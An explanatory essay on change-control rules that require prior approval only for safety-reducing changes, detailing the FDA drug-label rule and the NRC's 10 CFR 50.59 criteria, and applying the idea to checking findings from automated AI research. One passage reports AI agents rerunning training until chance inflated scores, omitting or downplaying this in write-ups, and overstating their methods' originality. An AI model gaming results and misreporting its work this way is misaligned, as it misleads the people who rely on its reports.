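# Change-control rules that require prior approval only for changes that reduce safety, and their use for automated AI research

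## What it means to review loosening and tightening changes differently

A company that sells an approved drug in the United States can add a warning to the drug's label today. It sends a notice to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, and may ship the drug with the new label as soon as the agency receives the notice. To take a warning off the label, the same company has to apply and then wait until FDA agrees. Both routes come from one regulation, which anyone can read in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. (The eCFR is the US government's online text of its regulations, and an NDA, or new drug application, is the file on which FDA approved the drug.)

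The regulation is an example of change control, the part of safety regulation that deals with what happens after approval. Once a regulator has approved a plant or a product, the operator may replace a pump, rewrite a procedure or learn of a side effect, and somebody has to decide which changes the regulator must see beforehand. One way is to sort changes by their effect on safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or the harm of an accident or misuse. A loosening change removes or weakens a safeguard, or uses up safety margin (the distance between normal operation and the point where something fails). A tightening change adds or strengthens a safeguard. In the simplest form of the rule, loosening changes need prior approval, meaning that a reviewer must agree before the change takes effect. Tightening changes can take effect without prior approval, and the reviewer is told at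 the time or afterwards, an arrangement called act-then-report.

No real rule requires prior approval only for changes that reduce safety. The rules for drug labels come about as close as any, but even they require a manufacturer to wait for approval before adding a new warning to the summary at the top of the label.

### The parts of a change-control rule

The US rule for nuclear power plants, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, is a convenient example because it has all the parts that a rule of this kind needs.

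Reviewing loosening and tightening changes differently starts from a baseline, the approved description against which people judge a change. For a reactor this is the final safety analysis report, in which the plant's owner describes the equipment and procedures and presents analyses showing that they will do their job. The baseline moves over time, because changes the owner has already made under the rule count as part of the report even before the next updated edition comes out. Engineers therefore compare a proposal with the plant as it is now. This is sensible, but it also means that ten reductions in margin can each look small even if they add up to a large one, because engineers measure each from where the last one ended.

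The nuclear rule defines a change as any modification, addition or removal that affects a piece of equipment's intended function, the way operators perform or control that function, or the evaluation showing that the equipment will perform it. Rewriting the steps of an emergency procedure probably counts, and redoing a safety calculation by a new method (a method change) can count even if nobody touches the plant. Repainting a corridor does not count. The definition matters because anything outside it skips all the later steps of the process.

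The direction test is the set of criteria that decides whether a change counts as loosening. The nuclear rule has eight criteria. Under four of them, a change needs prior approval if it would make an accident or a malfunction more than minimally more likely or more harmful, so a very small loosening can go ahead without approval. Whether a change adds or deletes something does not determine its direction. For example, a drug maker can delete an unsupported claim that its drug works without waiting for FDA approval, because the deletion protects patients.

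Each class of change then needs a procedure. A reactor owner must get a license amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a change that meets any of the eight criteria. The owner also needs an amendment to change the technical specifications, the operating limits in the license, even to make them stricter. The owner can make other changes without prior NRC approval.

In both industries the company first decides how to classify a change, so the rule also needs a record and a later check. Without a record, an outsider would have a hard time finding a misclassification, meaning a loosening change treated as tightening or neutral, or the reverse. A reactor owner must keep a written evaluation of why each change needed no amendment, and must send the NRC a summary of these evaluations at least every 24 months. FDA checks some manufacturing changes sooner. The maker gives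 30 days' notice, and within that time FDA can reply that the change needs prior approval. The regulator also needs the power to act on mistakes it finds. If FDA disapproves a manufacturing change that has already taken effect, it can order the maker to stop distributing the product.

People often name three US rules together, but they work differently. The drug-label rule lets makers strengthen most warnings by giving notice, but requires prior approval for most other wording changes. The nuclear rule lets owners make any change that meets none of the eight criteria and doesn't alter the technical specifications, and requires NRC approval for the rest. The chemical-plant rule, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires an employer to review changes before making them, whether they loosen or tighten safety, unless the change is a "replacement in kind", which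 OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The chemical rule therefore has a baseline and a definition of change, but it doesn't distinguish loosening from tightening, and the company does the review itself.

### Other ways to sort changes

The alternative is to require prior approval for every change, so that nobody has to judge whether a change loosens or tightens safety. But a regulator who has to approve everything builds up a backlog, and a new safety warning can be delayed behind a change to the shape of a bottle. Every improvement would also mean paperwork, so some companies would probably stop proposing them. The chemical-plant rule comes close to this approach. It stays workable mostly because the reviewers are inside the company and can work at its pace. This is also a weakness, because they answer to the people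 who want the change.

A regulator could instead approve nothing in advance and inspect later. FDA does this with minor manufacturing changes, such as swapping a machine for another of the same design and operating principles. The maker assesses the effects itself and describes the change in its next annual report. This works well when a mistake shows quickly and someone can undo it, as when a drug maker withdraws a batch of tablets that carry the wrong code. It doesn't work well when a mistake could cause irreversible harm, such as an explosion.

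Or the regulator can sort by size and ignore direction. The same eCFR regulation that governs drug labels treats most manufacturing changes this way, in three grades, according to how much potential a change has to harm the quality of the drug:

- With substantial potential for harm, the maker needs approval before it distributes the product. A new sterilization method belongs here.
- With moderate potential, the maker gives 30 days' notice and then goes ahead unless FDA objects.
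- With minimal potential, the maker puts the change in the annual report.

Grading changes by their possible harm avoids having to guess whether they will help or hurt. A new way of synthesizing an ingredient might make it purer or might introduce an impurity, and often nobody knows which until someone runs the tests. The drawback is that a large improvement waits as long as a large risk. FDA's regulation partly addresses this by letting makers start at once on changes that increase assurance of quality, such as an extra requirement in the drug's specification. This adds an exception based on direction, meaning whether a change helps or hurts, to a scheme based on size. The nuclear rule instead starts with a test of direction and adds a size threshold ("more than a minimal increase"). So regulators seem to choose where to put the direction test more than whether to have one.

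### Why the two directions get different treatment

Suppose a plant removes a relief valve that its engineers think it doesn't need. The valve was there for a rare event, and until that event happens, the plant looks the same whether or not the engineers were right. A mistaken loosening can go unnoticed for years and then do its harm all at once, so a later inspection may well come too late. A mistaken tightening usually shows up sooner, as a cost to the company that made the change, which has good reason to notice.

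The harm from waiting for approval also depends on the direction of the change. While FDA reviews a request to delete a warning, patients still have the warning, and the delay costs the company some money. If FDA also had to review requests to add a warning, patients would be less safe during the review because they would not yet have the warning.

The company proposing a change also usually gains from loosening safeguards, because they cost money and slow work down. Its opinion that a safeguard is unnecessary therefore deserves less trust than its opinion that it needs another one. This is only a tendency. A drug maker, for example, can have selfish reasons to add warnings, since a warning may help it in court.

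Finally, reviewers have limited time. If they didn't, they could approve every protective change the day it arrived, and there would be little reason to treat loosening and tightening changes differently. In practice, reviewing changes that improve safety leaves less time for reviewing those that don't. Sorting changes saves more time when a larger share of them are tightening, but does more harm when more of them are misclassified.

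Undoing a tightening change is a loosening change. A company that adds a safeguard without prior approval may therefore need approval to remove it, even if the safeguard turns out to be useless. This might discourage a cautious company from trying the safeguard at all.

The argument for treating the two directions differently rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can tell in advance whether a change is loosening or tightening. For example, a valve that closes faster than the old one stops a leak sooner but can also send a pressure surge back through the pipe, so it isn't obvious whether fitting it counts as tightening. The nuclear rule partly addresses this by requiring approval for any change that creates the possibility of a new type of accident, however good the change's purpose.

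The other assumption is that tightening rarely does harm, which FDA doesn't quite take for granted. A drug maker can use the fast route to add a warning about a side effect only if it has newly acquired information and the evidence that the drug causes the effect meets a set standard. A label full of speculative warnings could obscure the serious ones or discourage patients from taking a drug they need. Both assumptions seem right for most ordinary changes but doubtful for some important ones.

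### Automated AI research and the shortage of checking

Automated AI research now has the same shortage of reviewers, but no regulator has set a rule of this kind for it. In this field, AI agents do much of the work of improving and studying AI systems. An agent here is a language model with tools, such as a code editor and a computing cluster. It repeatedly proposes an experiment, writes and runs the code, and uses the result to decide what to try next, and it eventually writes up the work. People may choose the problem and read the report but do little in between.

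A good deal of this is already routine. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure measures activity rather than progress. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports company figures showing that in October agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks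 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Such work produces a stream of findings, which are research results, such as measurements or claimed improvements, on which someone may act. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, most of them on language models. The studies, which averaged 78 a week, contained 1.92 million numbers that the agents had linked to the output files behind them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a short statement of scope in areas of optimization theory and physical science, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could read. They estimated that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so it would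 be a waste to discard the rest unread. But that check doesn't show which of the unread results are wrong.

Agents' own write-ups are not a reliable guide to which results deserve a closer look. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each (hours of time on an AI chip) to invent a better training technique. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their working notes indicated that this would inflate the result. One model mentioned the reruns only in passing and the other left them out, and the evaluators had to check every result by hand. These models were no longer the newest by the time the test came out, but two newer ones, whose training data probably contained the answer, also overstated how original their methods were. Even honest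 write-ups can be hard to assess. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed another batch of agent-written papers, told R&D World that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

So people will check some findings before acting on them and others only afterwards, and they need a way to choose. One option is to sort findings by whether they would loosen or tighten a safeguard, and an experiment that Anthropic, another AI developer, published in April 2026 suggests why. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves by itself and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours,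 using about $18,000 of computing. The result then failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A developer who had relied on it to replace a stronger check with a cheap weak supervisor would have loosened a safeguard because of a result that didn't hold up. If the agents had instead wrongly reported that an existing supervisor was missing things, the developer would have paid for an extra check it didn't need.

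## How the US nuclear rule decides which plant changes need approval

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the NRC's rule for changes at reactors, a plant's owner first determines whether a change is safe and then whether it needs NRC approval. A safe change can therefore still need approval, and a change made without approval relies on the owner's judgment of safety, which the NRC hasn't checked. According to the NRC, most owners apply the rule with guidance based on a handbook from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The handbook's final draft is NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (February 2000), and the NRC endorsed a revised edition dated November 2000.

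One of NEI's examples is a small change to a pump. After steam drives a plant's turbine, it condenses to water, and a chain of pumps sends the water back to make more steam. The chain includes a standby condensate booster pump that starts automatically. Suppose this pump keeps starting when nothing is wrong, and the owner wants to add a delay before it starts. The delay would stop the needless starts, but the flow of water would take longer to recover when a running pump fails.

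### Screening

If the change would alter the technical specifications, the owner needs a license amendment. If a more specific regulation covers the change, that regulation applies instead. If neither is true of the pump delay, the owner's engineers then compare it with the baseline, the plant's safety analysis report, to see whether it affects a function that the report describes.

In NEI's version of this screening step, only changes with an adverse effect on a function go on to the full evaluation. Engineers consider, among other things, whether the change would make equipment less reliable, remove a backup, replace an automatic action with a manual one, or give operators more steps to carry out in an emergency. They have to include indirect effects, because extra heat from an unimportant machine can overload the cooling that an important one depends on.

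This step exempts beneficial changes from the eight criteria. If an owner replaces a drain valve with a type that is less likely to leak, and the new valve does everything else that the safety report relies on, the owner can install it without checking the criteria. The pump delay must still be checked against them, because NEI assumes it is long enough to affect a function in the report. A very short delay could presumably be exempt too.

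Some changes that look purely administrative also need a full evaluation. For example, a plant that moves its operators from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts might have them walk around the plant every six hours instead of every four. That schedule needs a full evaluation if the safety report assumes that a broken high-pressure pipe will go unnoticed for at most four hours. But owners can rewrite their instructions for accidents more severe than the plant was designed to withstand without applying the rule's criteria, because the safety report doesn't describe those instructions. This is a weakness of judging changes against a document, since the rule doesn't protect what the document omits, which here includes the instructions for the worst accidents.

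Screening also affects what the NRC can find out, because the rule's requirements for records and reports apply only to changes that get a full evaluation. NEI recommends that owners also write down why they screened a change out, but those notes stay in the plant's files. If engineers wrongly screen out a change that reduces safety, it won't appear in the owner's summary to the NRC, and an inspector would have to find it at the plant.

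### The criteria for the changes that remain

Engineers have to judge a change against each criterion separately. If the change makes an accident more frequent, the owner can't offset that by adding equipment that limits the harm. Engineers may evaluate linked parts of a project together, such as a larger pump and the extra cooling it needs, but they have to evaluate unrelated changes separately, even if the owner makes them at the same time.

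Under criterion (i), the owner needs approval if a change would make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent. Where engineers calculate the frequency, NEI allows an increase of up to 10 percent. It allows a larger increase if the frequency would stay below once in a million years or below a threshold specific to the plant. For the pump, the relevant event is a loss of the water supply. Suppose the engineers expect 0.1 of these a year, or one every ten years, and the delay would raise this to 0.105. That is an increase of 5 percent, so the change would not need approval under this criterion. It would need approval if the delay raised the frequency to 0.112, an increase of 12 percent.

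Engineers usually judge the frequency without such a calculation. If the effect is so small or uncertain that they can't reasonably conclude that the frequency has changed, NEI tells them to treat it as negligible. This favors going ahead when the effect is in doubt, which is a little surprising in a rule meant to catch changes that reduce safety. But the alternative would probably be worse, since few engineers could prove that a change has no effect on the frequency of any accident.

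Criterion (ii) concerns equipment failures. NEI's threshold here is much looser, and allows the likelihood of a malfunction in an individual component to double without approval. If a plant's whole emergency power system became twice as likely to fail, a total loss of power would probably become more than 10 percent more frequent, and the change would need approval under criterion (i). An owner also needs approval to reduce redundancy (having several pieces of equipment that can do the same job) or to make separate systems less independent, whatever the calculated likelihood. This example assumes that the pump delay passes criterion (ii), because it leaves the standby pump available.

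Criteria (iii) and (iv) concern the consequences of accidents and malfunctions. NEI takes consequences to mean the radiation dose to the public or to control room operators. Damage to expensive machinery doesn't count in this sense unless it increases someone's dose, though it might count under another criterion. Suppose the pump delay leaves the calculated doses unchanged.

Criteria (v) and (vi) require approval if a change creates the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result, from those in the safety report. This applies even if the change makes the plant safer overall. For example, an owner might need approval to add a safety device because it could fail in a way that nobody has analyzed. Engineers can tell whether a known accident has become more or less likely by comparing a new estimate with an old one, but a new type of accident has no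 old estimate, and the existing analysis doesn't show that the plant could cope with it. The designers may also be thinking mostly about the problem they set out to solve, so it makes sense for somebody else to review the change.

NEI reads both criteria fairly narrowly. A new accident counts only if it is about as likely as those already in the report, so an accident that needs several independent failures usually doesn't count. A new cause of a known accident doesn't count either. If the timer on the standby pump breaks and keeps the pump from starting, the result isn't new as long as the report already covers the loss of that pump. But an owner who added a normally open vent pipe next to an emergency cooling pump might need approval, because the vent could let gas into the system and stop it from working properly.

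Criterion (vii) protects the three barriers that hold radioactive material in: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system, and the containment building. The safety report gives numerical limits for each, such as the pressure the containment is designed to withstand. An owner needs approval for a change that would cause the plant to exceed one of these limits in an accident, or that would alter the limit itself. Only the first part is directional, because under NEI's guide an owner needs approval to make a limit stricter as well as looser. NEI's reason is that these limits are very important and owners rarely change them.

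Leaving deteriorated equipment as it is can also count as a change under this criterion. If the owner proposes not to repair a deteriorated heat exchanger, engineers must calculate how much higher the containment pressure would rise after an accident. If it would exceed the design pressure, the owner needs a license amendment.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts that advises the NRC, found a gap in the draft of criterion (vii). Its letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), gives the example of a hardened vent, which lets operators open the containment before the pressure inside gets high enough to make the building fail. Fitting one leaves the design limit unchanged but adds a way for the barrier to open. The committee wanted owners to need approval for any change that would probably reduce the margin between the design limit and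 the failure point. The NRC kept its own wording, which covers only changes that would exceed or alter a limit.

NEI concludes that the pump delay affects none of the barrier limits. The remaining criterion, (viii), applies only to method changes, so the owner can install the delay without NRC approval. The engineers put their reasons in the written evaluation. According to the eCFR, the owner must keep records of changes to the plant at least until the plant's license ends, but records of changes to procedures for only five years. The owner describes the delay in its next report to the NRC, by which time the pump may have been running with it for almost two years.

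### How much a dose may rise

For doses, the allowance for a minimal increase depends on how close the plant already is to the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose from an accident is D and the limit is L, the owner may increase the dose without approval by up to

0.1 × (L − D).

If a plant's dose is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25 rem, the owner may add 2 rem without approval, which is a tenth of the 20 rem gap. The owner of a plant closer to its limit may add less.

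There is also a ceiling. For some of the likelier accidents the NRC has set a guideline lower than the limit, which its reviewers use when they judge a plant's safety report, and the new dose must stay within that guideline. When a tube ruptures in a steam generator, for example, the guideline for the dose to a person's thyroid gland is 30 rem, a tenth of the 300 rem limit. If a plant's calculated dose is already above the guideline, the owner may add only 0.1 rem. NEI gives five worked examples:

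| Accident and dose | Dose now (rem) | Dose after the change (rem) | Largest increase allowed without approval (rem) | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling accident, thyroid | 50 | 70 | 25 | No |
| Steam generator tube rupture, thyroid | 25 | 29 | 5, because of the guideline | No |
| Fuel handling accident, thyroid | 25 | 65 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, whole body, control room operators | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
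| Fuel handling accident, thyroid, already above the guideline of 75 | 77 | 77.1 | 0.1 | No |

The rule measures each change from the plant's present state, as the two fuel handling accidents that start below the guideline show. Raising the dose from 50 to 70 rem needs no approval, but raising it from 25 to 65 rem does, even though the second plant ends up with the lower dose. The second owner could reach 65 rem without approval by making two unrelated changes, the first raising the dose from 25 to 50 rem and the second from 50 to 65, because each increase is within the allowance at the time.

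### Why the NRC began to allow small increases

The rule dates from 1962, but it has allowed minimal increases only since the NRC revised it in 1999. Before then, a change needed approval if it involved an "unreviewed safety question". According to the NRC's 1999 notice, a change did so if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction covered in the safety report, if it might create a different type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced the margin of safety on which a technical specification was based. Taken literally, this test required approval even for a change that might make an accident only slightly more likely.

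In practice, people disagreed about how literally to take the rule. NRC staff (1997) reported that they and plant owners interpreted the rule differently where its wording was unclear, and expected different things of it. The industry had written its own guide in 1989, and many owners built their procedures around it. The staff thought the guide's process was generally sound but couldn't endorse the document, partly because its advice on increases in probability and consequences didn't match the rule. The disagreement became acute in 1996, the year of the controversy over the Millstone plant in Connecticut.

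The strict wording also discouraged improvements. According to NEI, owners applied for amendments for many changes that hardly affected the plant, and they withdrew some beneficial changes when they found that these would need an amendment. NEI had an interest in a looser rule, but its complaint is plausible. A change that is beneficial overall can still slightly increase the likelihood of one malfunction, which was enough to require approval under the old test.

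In 1999 the NRC replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", which had led people to confuse whether a change was safe with whether the NRC needed to review it. Criteria (vii) and (viii) replaced the part of the old test about margins of safety. Sixty organizations and individuals commented, including 35 utilities with power reactors, and 40 of the commenters endorsed NEI's views.

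### The objection to the 10 percent allowance

The advisory committee supported the revision in May 1999, subject to several concerns. One was the 10 percent allowance for doses, which the NRC's staff and the industry had agreed on. The committee thought they hadn't justified the figure well enough, and asked them to explain why 10 percent was the right number and how they would keep owners from wearing away the margin by using the allowance repeatedly.

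Each change that uses the whole allowance leaves nine-tenths of the gap between the dose and the limit, so after n such changes 0.9ⁿ of the original gap remains. After seven changes, that is about 48 percent. In the example with a dose of 5 rem and a limit of 25, the dose rises to 7 rem, then 8.8, then 10.4, and reaches about 15.4 after the seventh change. After 22 changes, less than a tenth of the gap is left. The dose never reaches the limit, because each change uses only a tenth of the remaining gap.

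One member, Graham Wallis, made this point in comments attached to the letter. He suggested that the NRC might say openly that the rule was meant to let plants approach the limits gradually, at a manageable rate. That might be the right policy, he wrote, but it seemed quite different from the idea of a minimal change. He also argued that margins existed because predictions were uncertain, so reducing a margin would make sense if the predictions had become more certain. He knew of no argument showing that they had.

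The letter also records that some committee members thought the NRC's guideline for each accident was protection enough, because it limits the total increase as well as each separate one. Some thought the worry about the choice of 10 percent was "overwrought". They were probably right for many accidents. In the tube rupture example, the owner can add only 5 rem in total, however many changes it makes. For a fuel handling accident that starts at 25 rem, a second full-sized increase would exceed the guideline of 75 rem.

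Their answer is weaker where no lower guideline applies. In NEI's control room example, the only ceiling is the 5 rem limit. An owner who wanted to raise the dose from 4 rem to 4.5 in one change would need approval, but could make the same increase in seven separate changes without approval. Dose guidelines also don't limit how often accidents happen. For accident frequency, NEI's 10 percent is a share of the current frequency, so each step is larger than the last, and eight steps more than double the frequency. Engineers sort accidents into broad classes, such as those they expect in a typical year and those they expect once in a plant's lifetime. The main restraint is that a change always needs approval if it moves an accident into a more frequent class. A dose guideline also doesn't address Wallis's point about uncertainty, since a plant that moves closer to the guideline has less room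 for errors in its calculations.

These are the largest increases the rule allows, and they don't show how much margin plants have used. Many changes have no effect on doses, and some reduce them. An owner has to keep the calculated doses up to date, so a reader could compare successive editions of a plant's safety report to see how much they have changed. But the rule doesn't require the owner to add up the small increases, and the reports to the NRC describe changes one by one.

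The 10 percent allowance was still in NEI's final draft the following February. According to NRC's *SECY-00-0071, Draft Regulatory Guide (DG-1095)*, the committee then decided not to review the NRC's draft endorsement of the guide because it considered the remaining items matters of process. In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026), so the committee may have fewer occasions to raise such objections.

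### Simpler tests for plans and programs

Some changes at the same plants fall under rules that come much closer to a plain test of direction. The main ones are in 10 CFR 50.54, which covers three documents that every plant must have:

- Under paragraph (a), an owner may change the quality assurance program, which sets out how the plant checks its own work, as long as the change doesn't reduce the commitments that the NRC accepted.
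- Under paragraph (p), an owner needs prior approval for a change that would make the security plan less effective.
- Under paragraph (q), an owner needs prior approval for a change that would make the emergency plan less effective. Even without a loss of effectiveness, the changed plan must still meet the NRC's standards for emergency planning.

None of these paragraphs has an allowance for minimal reductions or a separate criterion for new kinds of accident. They can be simpler partly because changes to what they cover are easier to judge. A quality assurance program, for example, is largely a list of promises, so a reviewer can compare the old and new versions to see whether any promise was removed. A change to a pump is harder to judge because it can affect many accidents at once, some for the better and some for the worse.

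Judging whether a change makes an emergency plan less effective is harder than checking the change against a list of promises. Suppose an owner moves the plant's emergency center to a better-equipped building that takes staff 20 minutes longer to reach. People could reasonably disagree about whether the plan has become less effective, but the NRC reviews the move beforehand only if it has.

Some plants' licenses contain a standard fire protection condition that works in a similar way. According to NEI, it allows changes to the fire protection program without prior approval if they wouldn't adversely affect the plant's ability to shut down safely, and stay shut down, in a fire. The owner has to keep a written evaluation for the life of the plant. At first, owners also had to apply 10 CFR 50.59 to these changes, which caused confusion about which test governed. Now they apply it only to a change's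 effects on functions other than fire protection.

### The proposal to use calculations of overall risk

In early July 2026 the NRC proposed giving owners a different way to show that an increase is minimal. The proposal is part of a 553-page rulemaking that would change reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The rulemaking follows from Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump told the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations.

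The new route would rely on a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the combinations of failures that could lead to a serious accident. Engineers use it to estimate how often to expect damage to the reactor's core and how often to expect a large, early release of radioactive material. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would allow an owner to use small changes in these two frequencies as evidence that a plant change passes criteria (i) and (ii). The model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The owner would also have to maintain safety margins and defense in depth, which means several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one. The other criteria would still apply, and owners could keep using the present method.

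The proposal might let the owner make the pump delay without asking for approval. At present, if the delay made a loss of the water supply 12 percent more frequent, it would exceed NEI's threshold and the owner would have to ask. Under the proposal, the owner could calculate how much more often the core would be damaged. Plants have other ways to supply water, so a loss of the normal supply rarely leads to core damage, and the increase might be tiny. The owner could then go ahead if the change met the other conditions.

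The NRC argues that this would focus attention on changes that really matter for safety. It already accepts such calculations in other areas, including maintenance and fire protection, and a model of the whole plant can reveal weaknesses that engineers miss when they examine accidents one at a time. The NRC's explanation of the 1999 rule didn't allow owners to rely on these insights, although it left open the possibility for later. (NEI's draft guide did let engineers use a risk model to estimate the frequency of a particular accident.)

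An overall figure also has drawbacks. It combines many accidents, so an improvement in one place could probably hide a loosening in another. The classification would also depend more on the owner's model, and a loosening change could look harmless if the model left out a way for the plant to fail. Wallis warned in 1999 that if the NRC judged a minimal increase against an acceptable level of core damage frequency, the owner of a plant well below that level could argue for using up a tenth of its margin. The safest plants would have the most margin to use up, and Wallis wrote that such a plant might eventually reach the level at which the regulator would have to act.

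A second part of the proposal, on criterion (viii), would let owners make some method changes under a process the NRC had already approved.

The executive order set a deadline of November 23, 2026. *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that NRC officials said in March they expected to meet it. The July proposal was not yet final on October 28, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule, about the use of government test data in license applications, as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations to become final under the order. News coverage through December 1 mentioned no final version of the July proposal, so owners apparently still have to judge their changes by the 1999 criteria.

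## Rules for changing the analysis that shows something is safe

The owner of a nuclear plant relies on calculations to show that the plant would withstand an accident. If the owner replaces a calculation with one that gives a lower peak temperature or pressure, the plant appears to have more safety margin even though nothing in it has changed. The owner may then be able to use that margin to make physical changes that the old calculation would have ruled out. Criterion (viii) of 10 CFR 50.59 specifies which changes to the calculation method need NRC approval.

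### How a new calculation can use up margin

Suppose again that an owner wants to leave a deteriorated heat exchanger unrepaired, which would raise the pressure in the containment building after an accident. The building's design pressure is 60 pounds per square inch. The owner has two ways to calculate the peak pressure, the method in the plant's safety report and a newer computer model, and they give these results:

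| Method | Peak pressure if the owner repairs the heat exchanger | Peak pressure if the owner leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Method in the safety report | 57 | 62 |
| Newer model | 51 | 56 |

If the owner skipped the repair, the calculated pressure would exceed the limit under the old method, requiring a license amendment, but not under the newer model. An owner who could switch methods freely could therefore skip the repair without asking the NRC, as long as the change passed the other criteria.

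This can be safe. Engineers often make safety calculations pessimistic on purpose, for example by assuming that instruments are wrong in the worst direction, and the newer model may give a lower pressure because it describes the accident more accurately. But the pressure may also be lower because the model leaves something out, and you can't tell which from the number 51 alone. The old method's pessimism also gave some protection against undiscovered errors.

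*Summary of November 2, 1999, Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (McKenna, 1999) mentions a real case of this problem. A containment calculation assumed that more water would leave a steam generator as liquid, which reduced the calculated heat reaching the building. The owner had used a different method from the one in its safety report, and the NRC hadn't reviewed the new method beforehand.

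In its 1999 notice, the NRC explained that criterion (vii) protects the margin in the limits, and criterion (viii) protects the margin that comes from pessimistic methods. The NRC thought controlling methods was especially important because criterion (vii) lets an owner go right up to a limit without approval. If the owner could also choose how to calculate the distance to the limit, the limit wouldn't restrain the owner much.

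Five commenters disagreed, arguing that the limits were already conservative, so the methods didn't need to be controlled too. NEI would have controlled methods through guidance, but the NRC thought this wouldn't be rigorous enough to make owners apply the requirement uniformly. The NRC also considered requiring only that analyses meet applicable standards, but decided this was too vague.

### Comparing the plant before and after with the same method

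A method change can also hide the effect of a plant change. In the example, an owner might compare the old method's result for the repaired plant, 57, with the newer model's result for the unrepaired plant, 56. Skipping the repair would then appear to lower the pressure slightly, even though using either method for both cases shows that it would raise the pressure by 5.

In 1997, NRC staff held that an owner couldn't decide whether a plant change needed approval by comparing results from two different methods of analysis, according to the NRC's July 2026 proposal. The owner had to analyze the plant before and after the change with the same valid method, such as one the NRC had already approved. The staff took this position while accepting that growing knowledge and computing power would produce more accurate methods.

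This would stop the owner from reporting a rise of 5 as a fall of 1. It wouldn't settle whether the owner may start using the newer model, under which the unrepaired plant stays within the limit.

### When a method change needs approval

Criterion (viii) requires approval for a "departure" from a method that the safety report describes and that the owner uses in its safety analyses or to establish the design bases (roughly, what the equipment has to do and the values it has to meet). The definition of a departure has two parts:

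- If the owner changes an element of a method, such as an equation or an assumption, it needs approval unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same".
- If the owner changes to a different method, it needs approval unless the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application.

A result is conservative here if it is closer to the limit than the old result. Suppose the pressure limit is 60, and the owner updates one equation in the old containment method, which raises the calculated pressure from 57 to 58. The owner can make this change without approval. If the update instead lowers the calculated pressure to 54, the owner probably needs approval.

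Many readers will expect the reverse, because 58 sounds like bad news about the plant and 54 sounds like good news. But the plant is the same in both cases, and what changes is how much room the owner has for later changes. The first update leaves 2 pounds of room instead of 3, so it is a tightening change. The second leaves 6, and the owner could use the extra 3 to justify weaker equipment. (If the update took the result above 60, the owner would have a different problem, because the plant would no longer appear to meet its limit.)

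"Essentially the same" allows a little movement away from the limit. The difference has to be within the margin of error for that type of analysis, and it can't be a factor in whether the plant meets a limit. If the calculated pressure fell from 57 to 56.9, and a difference of that size was routine for such calculations, the owner could probably go ahead without prior approval. The owner can check the difference by running the old and new versions for the same plant conditions. The NRC intended only "a small degree of flexibility", to avoid reviews of changes too small to matter.

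Whether a higher result is conservative depends on the limit. Emergency pumps need a certain pressure at their inlets to work properly. In one of the NRC's examples, the safety report assumes that pressure in the containment building adds nothing to the inlet pressure, and the owner wants to count five pounds of that pressure. This moves the calculated inlet pressure further from the required minimum, which makes the result less conservative, so the owner needs approval. A model that predicted higher pressure in the building could therefore be conservative for the strength of the building but not for the pumps, if the pump analysis counted that pressure. Engineers would have to check every analysis that uses the model.

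### Telling a method from an input

The test covers only methods, so engineers have to separate them from inputs. Inputs are values taken directly from the plant's physical characteristics, such as flow rates, temperatures and tank sizes. The method is the framework that turns inputs into a result, including equations, physical constants, assumptions and statistics. A change to an input counts as a change to the plant, and engineers judge it against the other seven criteria.

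In one pair of examples in the NRC's notice, a safety analysis allows for the possibility that certain instruments read slightly wrong. If the owner wants to assume instead that they read correctly, this is a method change, and it needs approval because it moves the result away from the limit. But if the owner replaces an instrument and puts the new instrument's error into the same calculation, this is a change to an input, and criterion (viii) doesn't apply. Both changes might produce the same number, but in the second case the owner has changed something in the plant, and the analysis allows for any remaining error as fully as before.

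A number that looks like an input is sometimes part of the method. To calculate how an earthquake would affect pipes, engineers assume a damping value, which represents how quickly the shaking dies away. In one of the NRC's examples, an owner raises this value from 0.5 percent to 2 percent. This lowers the calculated stresses even though the pipes haven't changed, so the owner needs approval.

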